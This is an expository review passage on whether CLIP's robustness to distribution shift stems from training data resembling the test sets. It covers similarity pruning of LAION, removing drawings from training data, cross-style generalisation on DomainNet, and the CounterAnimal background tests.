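If few of a test set's images have copies in CLIP's training data, those copies can have only a small effect on accuracy, even if CLIP has memorised them all. The median share of test images with copies was 2.2%, and the average was 3.2%. Nine test sets had no copies, including ObjectNet, whose photographs are newer than CLIP's training data. Copies seemed to raise accuracy by more than 0.1 points in only seven test sets.

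The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, 12.1% of which had copies. By the formula above, CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the copied photographs than on the others. Country211, which tests whether a model can identify the country where a photo was taken, had the most copies, at 21.5%, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Radford and colleagues found that the captions of the copied photos often did not mention the place, so training on those photos did not teach CLIP where they were taken.

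The team acknowledged two weaknesses in the check. Nobody can go through 400 million images to see how many copies the detector missed. The copied images may also be easier or harder than the clean ones, which would distort the comparison. In one set of video clips, many of the supposed copies were black frames between scenes, which made accuracy on the copied part appear 20 points lower. But earlier studies of large pretrained models had also found few copies and little effect on accuracy. Cherti and colleagues ran only a simple duplicate check for their LAION models, relying partly on such findings.

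Copies therefore seem to explain very little of CLIP's accuracy. But if the test set contains a pencil sketch of a lighthouse, training on another such sketch could help CLIP almost as much as training on the test image itself. A duplicate detector should not flag the other sketch, because it is not a copy.

### Measuring how close the training data come

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this wider suspicion on LAION-400M. They measured the similarity of two images a and b by the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, which they took from the image encoder of an existing CLIP model:

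s(a, b) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way. For a test image t and a training set D, the nearest-neighbour similarity is the highest value for any training image x:

n(t, D) = max s(t, x) over all x in D

The table compares LAION-400M with ImageNet's training images by this measure. A near duplicate, such as a slightly shifted or cropped copy, is a training image within a distance of 0.05 of the test image in CLIP's image space.

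| Test set | Test images | With near duplicates in ImageNet | With near duplicates in LAION-400M | Nearest neighbour is in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 | 17% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 10 | 24 | 39% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 | 47% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 63% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 | 88% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 98% |

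LAION has near duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, while ImageNet has near duplicates of 0.04%. LAION's duplicates are too few to account for CLIP's accuracy. Even if CLIP got all the duplicated sketches right only because of the duplicates, they would add just 3.1 points to its score. On ImageNet-R, duplicates could add at most 1 point.

The last column is more worrying because, for nearly every sketch and most renditions, the web training set contains a closer match than ImageNet does. For ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two training sets in how similar their closest images were to the test images.

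### Evidence that similarity matters

CLIP does better on test images that closely resemble images in its training data. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 35% of sketches with a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a similarity close to 1. The same trend appeared on the other ImageNet test sets.

This correlation doesn't prove that the similar training images caused the higher accuracy. People may draw some objects more often because they are easy to recognise in a drawing, and sketches of those objects would then have similar images on the web and also be easy to classify. Testing whether the similar images caused the higher accuracy requires removing them and training the model again.

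Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with LAION-200M, which they made by removing near-duplicate images from LAION-400M. Halving the dataset reduced the compute needed for training and lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on sketches by only 0.8 points each. They then removed another 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with those most similar to a test set, starting with those least similar to it, or choosing at random. Accuracy on that test set fell much faster when they removed the most similar images first than when they chose at random. When they removed the least similar images first, accuracy held up until only 100 million images were left.

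A model trained on the 100 million images closest to all six test sets averaged 50.7% on them, the same as a model trained on all of LAION-200M. A model trained on a set of the same size, chosen without using the test images, averaged 43.7%. The result is also a warning about benchmarks, because selecting training data for its similarity to the test images can produce the same scores from half the data. The researchers did not recommend their selection as a general method.

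On the digit-recognition tests MNIST and SVHN, removing the LAION images closest to ImageNet-Sketch or to ImageNet's test images sometimes raised CLIP's accuracy, and removing the furthest ones sometimes lowered it. This is evidence against the idea that the closest images are just the best in LAION, because removing the best images would damage CLIP on any task.

Even so, these experiments removed at least a quarter of the training set at a time, which is far more than the images that closely resemble particular test images. The large drops in accuracy therefore do not measure how much those similar images contribute.

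### Pruning the web down to ImageNet's distance

For their main experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a limit on how similar a web image may be to a test image, and they took it from ImageNet. For each test image t, they found the similarity of its nearest neighbour among ImageNet's training images. They then removed a web image x if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > n(t, ImageNet)

Suppose the test image is a pencil sketch of a teapot, and the closest image in ImageNet is a photo of a white teapot with a similarity of 0.62. The rule would treat these invented web images as follows:

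| Web image | Similarity to the test sketch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same sketch, slightly cropped | 0.98 | Removed |
| Another pencil sketch of a teapot | 0.75 | Removed |
| A photo of a blue teapot | 0.58 | Kept |
| A pencil sketch of a giraffe | 0.35 | Kept |

The researchers also added ImageNet's training images to the web data, with captions such as "a photo of a teapot". After pruning, the nearest training image to each test image is exactly as close as it is for a model trained only on ImageNet. If CLIP's advantage on sketches came mainly from having training images more similar to the test images, it should now largely disappear.

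The team pruned the data separately for each test set and once for all six together, then trained a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from scratch on each version. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the data, and pruning for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million. Pruning for each of the other four test sets removed only 140,000 to 380,000. The table gives accuracy without pruning, after pruning for the two stylised test sets, and after pruning for all six.

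| Test set | No pruning | Sketch | ImageNet-R | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 0 | 8.3 million | 5.7 million | 12.4 million |
| ImageNet | 68.66% | 68.34% | 68.71% | 68.05% |
| ImageNetV2 | 59.70% | 59.52% | 59.60% | 58.61% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.21% | 44.78% | 46.92% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.90% | 69.35% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.33% | 22.70% | 23.44% | 22.15% |
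| ObjectNet | 43.99% | 44.12% | 45.08% | 44.39% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches by 5.4 points, from 50.21% to 44.78%. The model still scored 68.34% on ImageNet, for which the ImageNet trend line predicts roughly 14% on sketches. Its effective robustness is therefore

ρ ≈ 44.8 − 14 = 30.8 points

Without pruning, the same calculation gives about 36 points, since ImageNet accuracy, and therefore the prediction, was nearly the same. The removed images account for about 15% of CLIP's effective robustness on sketches.

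The conclusion does not depend on the exact position of the trend line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also list a ResNet-101 trained only on ImageNet, which scores 77.21% on ImageNet but 27.58% on sketches. The pruned CLIP model scores 17 points higher on sketches, although it scores 9 points lower on ImageNet.

Pruning for all six test sets at once lowered accuracy on sketches and renditions a little further and hardly changed the rest. The study's text says that accuracy fell on all six tests, but its table shows a rise of 0.4 points on ObjectNet. Such small differences probably mean little, since removing the 274,325 images too close to ImageNetV2 raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 1.3 points for no obvious reason.

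The suspicion also had the least evidence on ObjectNet. OpenAI's detector found no copies of ObjectNet images, and LAION-400M contains no near duplicates of them. The nearest neighbours of ObjectNet images in LAION-400M are about as similar to them as those in ImageNet. Yet the model whose training data was pruned for all six tests scores 44.39% on ObjectNet, compared with 36.63% for ResNet-101, which is more accurate on ImageNet. Training images unusually close to the test images cannot explain this lead.

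The team repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's training images and got similar results. In that repeat, accuracy on sketches fell from 48.61% to 43.22% after pruning for ImageNet-Sketch. The version with ImageNet added is more useful because it partly answers the objection from Shi and colleagues that ImageNet is itself a distribution shift for a web-trained model. The models in that version had trained on ImageNet images and were still far above the line on sketches.

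### What the pruning left in

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model, although OpenAI had abandoned CLIP's image vectors for finding copies. CLIP tends to give two soccer balls nearly identical vectors, which matters less when the aim is to remove similar images as well as copies. But this tendency could make the similarity limit too loose. If CLIP's vectors depend more on what an image shows than on its style, an ImageNet photo of a teapot may count as quite close to a test sketch of one. The rule would then keep every drawing that is no closer to the sketch than the photo is.

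The team acknowledged that it might not have removed every highly similar image. As a check, it used a larger CLIP model to remeasure the similarity between the test sets and ImageNet's training images. The two models' similarity scores had correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set. This shows that the choice of CLIP model matters little, but both models could make the same mistakes. A network trained for another purpose, such as OpenAI's duplicate detector, would have been a more independent check.

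A limit on the nearest neighbour's similarity also does not restrict how many training images fall just below it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the training images whose similarity to a test image was more than 90% of the limit. For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned web data had 8.9 million such images and ImageNet had about 131,000, a ratio of 68 to 1. For ImageNet-R the ratio was 61 to 1. The pruned dataset is as far from the sketches as ImageNet is, measured by the nearest image, but it has far more images that are almost as similar. The team expected this large and varied group to strongly influence CLIP's accuracy.

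The most serious limitation is that drawings of things not in the test set stay in the training set. The giraffe drawing in the invented example stays because giraffes are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so ImageNet-Sketch has no giraffe for it to resemble. CLIP could learn from many such drawings how pencil lines represent fur, edges and shadows, and combine this with what it knows about teapots from photographs to recognise drawn teapots. The team raises this possibility, asking whether CLIP can learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photos of dogs.

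In the table above, pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R to 69.35%, slightly below the 69.48% from pruning for ImageNet-R itself. This suggests that style matters beyond the individual test images, since training images similar to one set of drawings also help with another. The comparison isn't quite even, because pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed 2.6 million more images.

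The experiment therefore rules out the simplest explanation, that CLIP does well on sketches mainly because it has seen the same sketches or unusually close ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues make the stronger claim that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better. But they did not vary diversity in this experiment, and the drawings left in the training data could also explain CLIP's performance. They are more careful elsewhere in the discussion, where they leave diversity to future work and do not claim to have measured CLIP's accuracy on a truly unfamiliar kind of image.

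That would have required removing every drawing from the training set, and they doubted that anyone could say exactly what counts as one, because a photograph may show a tattoo or a mug with a small sketch on it. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) later estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all six tests, around 11 million, were still renditions. They trained CLIP on data that excluded the whole drawing style.

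## Training without drawings and paintings

Accuracy on drawings shows how well CLIP performs on an unfamiliar style only if its training data contained no drawings, but similarity pruning had left millions of them in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, calls this problem domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain the style that is supposed to be new in the test, even if no training image closely matches a test image. They tried to remove the whole style from the training data and measured how much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions was left.

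### Sorting the web by style

LAION-200M had no style labels, so one member of the team labelled 19,000 random images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Pictures with fine surface detail counted as natural, even if they had a watermark or a fake background, and so did high-quality computer renderings. Pictures with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. Borderline cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, counted as ambiguous.

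The annotator labelled 750 to 1,000 images an hour, starting from the guesses of a rough classifier. Some mistakes are likely at that speed, but when two other team members relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority vote matched the original label on 93% of them.

The team then used 13,000 of the labelled images to train two classifiers, one to pick out natural images and one to pick out renditions. They set each classifier's confidence threshold so that 98% of the images it selected from a validation set were correctly classified. At thresholds this strict, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set and 35% of the renditions. From LAION-200M, they selected about 57 million natural images, which became LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, which became LAION-Rendition. The other 127 million images went into neither set.

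| Dataset | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M pruned for all six test sets | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet's training images | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The strict figures are lower bounds, and the true shares may be far higher. The annotator had labeled 4,978 of the 19,000 LAION images (26%) as renditions.

By the strict count, similarity pruning removed only about a quarter of LAION's renditions. The pruned dataset still had more than 2,000 times as many as ImageNet.

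The test sets also mix natural images with drawings and paintings. Besides the ImageNet variants, the team used DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, paintings, clip art, infographics and quick doodles in 345 classes. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images each, 49 of the ImageNet-Sketch images and 101 of DomainNet's paintings were natural. The team therefore made clean versions of the test sets with the same strict classifiers, which kept 34,564 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch and 15,847 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R.

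### CLIP trained on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from scratch on all of LAION-Natural and on random subsets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. For each one they trained a counterpart on the same number of random images from LAION-200M. They compared the two by the ratio

r = accuracy after training on photographs only / accuracy after training on random web images

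If drawings in the training data made no difference, r would be 1. On the clean test sets, r was about 1 or slightly higher for photographs but only about 0.4 for most kinds of rendition. It hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

The table gives average accuracy on the clean test sets for models trained on 57 million images. For the last two rows, the team replaced some of the photographs with renditions and kept the total the same.

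| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Photographs and 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without drawings in its training data, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions (r = 0.45). Similarity pruning for ImageNet-Sketch had reduced CLIP's accuracy on sketches by only about a tenth. The photographs-only model averages 22.0% on renditions in the original test sets, 4.2 points more than in the clean test sets, probably because the original sets contain some photographs. The model trained on random web images scores only 1.1 points higher on the original sets than on the clean ones.

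The last two rows show that clear renditions are enough to restore the lost accuracy. LAION-Natural also leaves out ambiguous images and keeps only the photographs that its classifier found most typical, and either choice could have caused the loss. But swapping in 13 million renditions brought accuracy back to the level reached with random web images, while lowering accuracy on photographs by less than 1 point.

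Drawings and paintings may not be the only training images that could help. The team expects pictures that combine both styles, such as a photograph with a large drawn element, to help a great deal, but did not test them separately. The team also did not match the objects in the two datasets. If web users draw dragons more often than they photograph them, leaving out drawings also leaves out most of the dragons. However, the photographs-only model does well on photographs of the test classes, so missing objects probably explain little of the drop.

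To compare these models with the ImageNet trend line, the team trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet subsets of different sizes. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the CLIP models trained only on photographs have about the same effective robustness as those trained on random web images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, they have the lowest effective robustness of the web-trained models and lie much closer to the ImageNet line than models trained on LAION-Rendition.

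The paper concludes that accuracy drops to "levels similar to" those of ImageNet-trained models. The team made this comparison by eye, plotting effective robustness without calculating how much remained. The few renditions in ImageNet did not distort the comparison. ResNets trained on about a million ImageNet images that a classifier had labeled as natural did no worse on renditions than networks trained on ordinary ImageNet subsets of similar size.

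Fang and colleagues had not established which property of the training images makes CLIP robust. Much of CLIP's robustness to renditions comes from the renditions in its training images. But CLIP keeps its effective robustness on ObjectNet when renditions are removed from the training images, so something about the web's photographs must be responsible for it.

### How many renditions CLIP needs

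Training on photographs helps CLIP recognise drawings. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to photograph sets of different sizes, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. But adding a small number of renditions raised that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on photographs, though the benefit soon levelled off.

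With the total number of images fixed, a balanced mixture of photographs and renditions gave the best overall accuracy. The paper's text gives the best range as one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives it as one to three renditions per photograph. An equal mix falls within both ranges. Models trained on these mixtures had effective robustness between that of models trained only on photographs and that of models trained only on renditions. Nguyen and colleagues had also found intermediate robustness when they mixed whole web sources.

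A model trained on 57 million random web images does almost as well on drawings as one trained on the mixture with 13 million renditions. This may seem odd if the random images include only 4.5 million renditions, as the strict count of 7.9% implies. But if the hand labels are representative and the true share is 26%, the random images include about 15 million renditions, and similar accuracy is expected.

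### A style that CLIP has never seen

Leaving out every rendition is a severe test, because a model trained on web data has usually learned several other styles before it is tested on a new one. Training on those styles may help it learn which features of an object stay the same when the style changes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues studied this effect of training on several styles in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using the six styles of DomainNet.

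They started with ImageNet-Captions and added DomainNet's photographs, then different combinations of the other five styles, with simple captions such as "a sketch of a penguin" or "an image of a penguin". For each test style, they kept the mixtures about the same size, except for a slightly smaller one with only photographs. They tested every model on 15 classes in the test style, including penguin, pizza and saxophone, with all 345 DomainNet classes as possible answers.

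The experiment separates two cases. In one, the training data lacks a whole style. In the other, it includes both the style and the class, but never in the same image. For example, it might include photographs of penguins and sketches of other animals, but no sketches of penguins. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
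|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Photographs and 330 classes in the test style | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Photographs, the four other styles and 330 classes in the test style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| The same, with the 15 test classes in the test style as well | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

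CLIP can improve on a style it has not been trained on. Training on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the DomainNet training data contained no sketches. This closed a little over two fifths of the gap to the 44.3% reached when the training data also included sketches of the test classes. For clip art, training on the other styles closed a similar share of the gap.

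The benefit of training on other styles depends on the style being tested. It did not improve accuracy on paintings, which often contain about as much detail as photographs and were the style on which the photographs-only model already did best. For sketches, most of the gain came from clip art and paintings, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy. For clip art, sketches were the most useful addition. Having some training styles that resemble the new one therefore matters more than having many styles.

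Even when the training data covered many styles, examples of the test classes in the test style still helped. When Kempf and colleagues added these examples in stages, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to their number for every style except doodles. CLIP reached its best accuracy only after they had added all the examples.

### Why some sketches can be worse than none

Adding sketches of 330 classes to the training data did not help CLIP recognise sketches of the other 15. When the rest of the training data was only photographs, adding the sketches left accuracy on sketches almost unchanged, and the equivalent addition of clip art lowered accuracy on clip art by 3.2 points. When the training data included all the other styles, the model trained without sketches scored 2 points higher on sketches than the model trained with sketches of 330 classes. This difference is only slightly larger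 than the spread between training runs, but even a lack of benefit would be surprising.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns a shortcut. Every sketch in its training data belongs to one of the 330 classes, which don't include penguins, so it can learn that a sketch is never a penguin. Suppose that, based on shape alone, CLIP gives a penguin sketch a score of 2.0 for "penguin" and 1.8 for "duck." If pencil lines add 0.5 to every class CLIP has seen in sketches, "duck" rises to 2.3 and CLIP picks the wrong class. Although CLIP learns something about the style from the training sketches, it also becomes biased toward the classes they show.

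To test this, they replaced the training sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of classes that do not occur in DomainNet. A preference for these classes could not lower accuracy, because none of them was a possible answer.

| Training data | Sketches of 330 possible answers | Sketches of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and sketches | 19.2% | 27.1% |
| Photographs, the four other styles and sketches | 28.1% | 36.9% |

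Accuracy on the 15 test classes rose by about 8 points in both cases. The new sketches also came from a different source, which might have helped by itself. But in a further experiment, the team kept the new sketches in the training data and gradually removed the competing classes. Accuracy rose at nearly every step, even though the model saw sketches of fewer kinds of object. This would be hard to explain without the shortcut. An ordinary classifier trained on labels improved by 7.9 points after the same replacement, so the problem is not specific to captions.

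People who use CLIP cannot easily avoid this problem, because they choose the class names after training. If those names include some objects that people often draw and others that they rarely draw, CLIP may mistake drawings of the rarely drawn objects for the often drawn ones, even if it recognises both in photographs.

The main results held with other image encoders and with SigLIP's loss, but the benefit of extra styles was smaller when Kempf and colleagues used a larger web dataset as the base. With about 10 million web images from Conceptual Captions, adding the other four styles raised accuracy on sketches by 2.9 points, compared with 12.2 in the matching run on ImageNet-Captions. They attribute this partly to domain contamination, since the web images already included many sketches and clip-art images. The shortcut remained, as adding only sketches of the 330 classes to this dataset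 lowered accuracy on the other 15 from 48.3% to 41.7%.

### Why doodles were the exception

Doodles from DomainNet's "quickdraw" set consist of a few rough strokes. One CLIP model trained on all six styles, but saw no doodles of 15 test classes, such as penguin and pizza. It classified 50.7% of doodles correctly for the classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7% for the other 15. It had learned to recognize doodles, but it could not combine this with what it had learned about the 15 classes from other pictures.

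Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. About half of them named the style, so CLIP could match a doodle with its caption partly by recognising it as a doodle. The image encoder did place doodles far from other pictures. When the captions used only neutral words such as "image", the doodle vectors moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the 15 unseen classes still fell, to 0.7%.

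The team therefore examined the image encoder's representations of sketches and clip art using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image vector as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,096. They counted how many of the most important features a class shared across styles, for instance between photographs and sketches of a lion. Compared with training on photographs only, training on other styles increased this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clip art and 4.1 for sketches. The models that did better on unfamiliar styles thus represented the same object more similarly across styles.

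For doodles, they also compared circuits, meaning the neurons that contribute most to recognising a class and the connections between them. They estimated how much the score for the right class would change if a neuron's output were zero, and kept the most important 10% of neurons in each layer. For the neurons A that matter for doodles of lions and the neurons B that matter for paintings of lions, the overlap is

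J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either. If each group has 100 neurons and 50 are in both, J is 50/150, or 0.33. A second measure also takes the connections into account and runs from 0 to 1.

In the model with neutral captions, doodles shared the fewest neurons with other styles. Their average similarity on the second measure was 0.218, while the other styles ranged from 0.246 for infographics to 0.281 for clip art. The model's final vectors for doodles had moved closer to those for other styles, but the computation that produced them remained more separate. A separate circuit can work for classes that the model has seen as doodles, but it can't use what the model learned about penguins from photographs.

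Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires enough shared features and circuits. This is plausible, but the differences in similarity are modest, and generalisation clearly failed for only one style. The separate circuits and the low accuracy may also both arise because doodles look so unlike other pictures. To test whether sharing circuits improves generalisation, one would have to make a model share more of them and see whether it then recognises new doodles.

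### How much of the robustness was an illusion

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in their abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", where OOD means "out-of-domain". The evidence better supports the milder claim on their project page, that renditions in the training set "significantly influenced" CLIP's performance.

A CLIP model trained on 57 million photographs handled differences in style far less well than OpenAI's best model, which scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R. This counts against one common reading of OpenAI's 2021 results, that a model with enough photographs and captions learns to recognize objects despite differences in style. The experiments stop at 57 million images, and OpenAI used 400 million, so a larger collection of photographs might do better. But r stayed nearly constant while the number of images grew fourteenfold, which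 gives little reason to expect it.

Accuracy of 17.8% on renditions is still far above chance, which is below 1% on these test sets. Some of it may come from drawings that the classifier failed to remove, since its precision for natural images was 95% on new test images. But networks trained on ImageNet also recognise some sketches despite having seen hardly any, so learning from photographs does carry over to drawings. CLIP's advantage over its predecessors in this respect is much smaller than it had appeared.

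Removing the renditions from the training data left effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet almost unchanged, so there is no evidence that robustness on photographs is an illusion. Mayilvahanan and colleagues still expect the same problem with other kinds of shift, and LAION may well contain many casual snapshots like those in ObjectNet. They leave testing this to future work. Filtering out such snapshots would be harder than filtering out drawings, because unusual viewpoints and untidy rooms form a less distinct category.

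Kempf and colleagues also found evidence that CLIP does more with drawings than match them to similar ones. When trained on sketches of unrelated objects and pictures in the other styles, it reached 36.9% accuracy on sketches of classes it had never seen sketched, compared with 44.3% when its training included sketches of those classes. They suggest that this ability could also explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy after similarity pruning, but they do not rule out other factors.

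Results on other kinds of combination are mixed. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) trained CLIP-style models on synthetic scenes in which each object combined several properties. The models recognised unseen combinations almost perfectly once training covered about half of 400 possible objects, or about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. CLIP itself did not generalise to new combinations in the same study, so the ability seems to depend on how thoroughly the training data cover the possibilities. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* found that the contents of CLIP's training data predicted its accuracy on images with pairs of objects that never occurred together in that data.

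Domain contamination also affects research on methods meant to help models generalise. Researchers often take a model pretrained on web data, fine-tune it on several styles and test it on another style, which it may already have seen in pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that it is unclear whether recent gains come from better fine-tuning methods.

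A more direct test of CLIP would be to remove one style from a web-scale dataset. For example, a model could train on millions of paintings and pieces of clip art, but no sketches, and then be tested on sketches. Kempf and colleagues propose sorting LAION into several styles for this purpose, but they did not have the computing power to train on the sorted dataset.

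## Animals on unusual backgrounds and other misleading cues

The shifted versions of ImageNet expose the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, but they may miss spurious features that CLIP learned from the web. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test dataset, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's mistakes. It shows each kind of animal on two backgrounds, one where a CLIP model does well and one where it does badly.

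### From snow to grass

The team downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, using names from ImageNet's list of classes. They removed pictures that were mislabelled or damaged, or in which the animal was hard to see. Then they labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other kinds.

Next they tested a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photographs on the background with the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group, and those on the background with the lowest accuracy became its "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

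The table gives average accuracy over the 45 animals, first for the model used to choose the photographs, then for four pairs of CLIP and ImageNet models with similar accuracy on the easy backgrounds.

| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
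| VGG-11, ImageNet | 73.37% | 56.12% | 17.25 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

The ImageNet network does better on the hard backgrounds in three of the four pairs, by 1.6 to 4.7 points, and the two models are about equal in the fourth. The ImageNet network's leads are small compared with CLIP's lead on drawings. The dataset's project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, claims that ImageNet models "are more robust than CLIPs", but the paper limits this claim to the spurious features that CounterAnimal captures.

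### A test chosen by one model's errors

The team biased this comparison by selecting hard backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. ImageNet-A has the same flaw, except that the model used for selection was ResNet-50. The team also used the same photographs to choose the backgrounds and to measure the drop. With roughly 130 to 160 photographs per group, a difference of 5 points can easily arise by chance, and picking each animal's best and worst backgrounds makes such chance differences look like a weakness.

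There are signs that this happened. The model used to choose the photographs has the largest drop. When Wang and colleagues replaced its single prompt with an average over OpenAI's 80 templates, the drop shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and they concluded that their procedure had mainly overfitted the prompt. A larger model trained on the same data scored higher on beavers on grass, the hard setting (85.0%), than on beavers in water, the easy one (75.7%).

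To answer the objection, the team built a second version of the dataset in the same way, but used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds. This changed the choices for many animals. The hard background for ostriches, for example, became rock instead of water. The table compares the drops on the two versions.

| Model | Drop, chosen with CLIP | Drop, chosen with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
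| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 20.9 | 20.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |

The ranking of the two families reverses on the second version, where ResNet-101 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 have similar accuracy on easy backgrounds but CLIP is 8 points ahead on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that models trained on different data learn different spurious features. But neither version can establish which family is more robust overall.

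The larger CLIP models have almost the same drop on the version with backgrounds that mislead one small CLIP model as on the version with backgrounds that mislead a ResNet-50. This is only weak support for the idea that CounterAnimal captures something peculiar to CLIP. The ImageNet networks seem to have more similar weaknesses, since all of them have much larger drops on the ResNet-50 version.

A count that did not depend on CLIP's accuracy gives better evidence that the backgrounds matter. The team searched LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, for 44 of the animals and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches for each. The easy background was more common for 36 animals and the hard one for 7, with one tie. Polar bears appeared on snow in 17 matches and on grass in 1. Some counts are very small, but the pattern is what one would expect if CLIP had learned from the web which animals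 go with which backgrounds.

### Misleading backgrounds and similar animals

Photographs with different backgrounds also differ in other ways. For example, a flamingo is usually flying when photographed against the sky and standing when photographed in water. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) therefore tried to identify which part of the image caused each of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal. They divided each image into regions, hid one region at a time from the image encoder, and measured how much the score for CLIP's answer fell. If the important regions lay mostly outside the animal, they attributed the error to the background.

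ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard ones were background-driven. On this reading of the figures, background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

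This seriously challenges the usual reading of CounterAnimal, but the method may underestimate the effect of backgrounds. CLIP could rely mainly on a big cat's coat and still use the trees behind it to distinguish between two similar species. If the trees led to the wrong species, the method would attribute the error to the animal.

Tests that put the same object on different backgrounds avoid the problem of pose. One such test is Waterbirds, whose images were not chosen based on CLIP's errors. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that an OpenAI CLIP model correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land. It correctly classified 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water.

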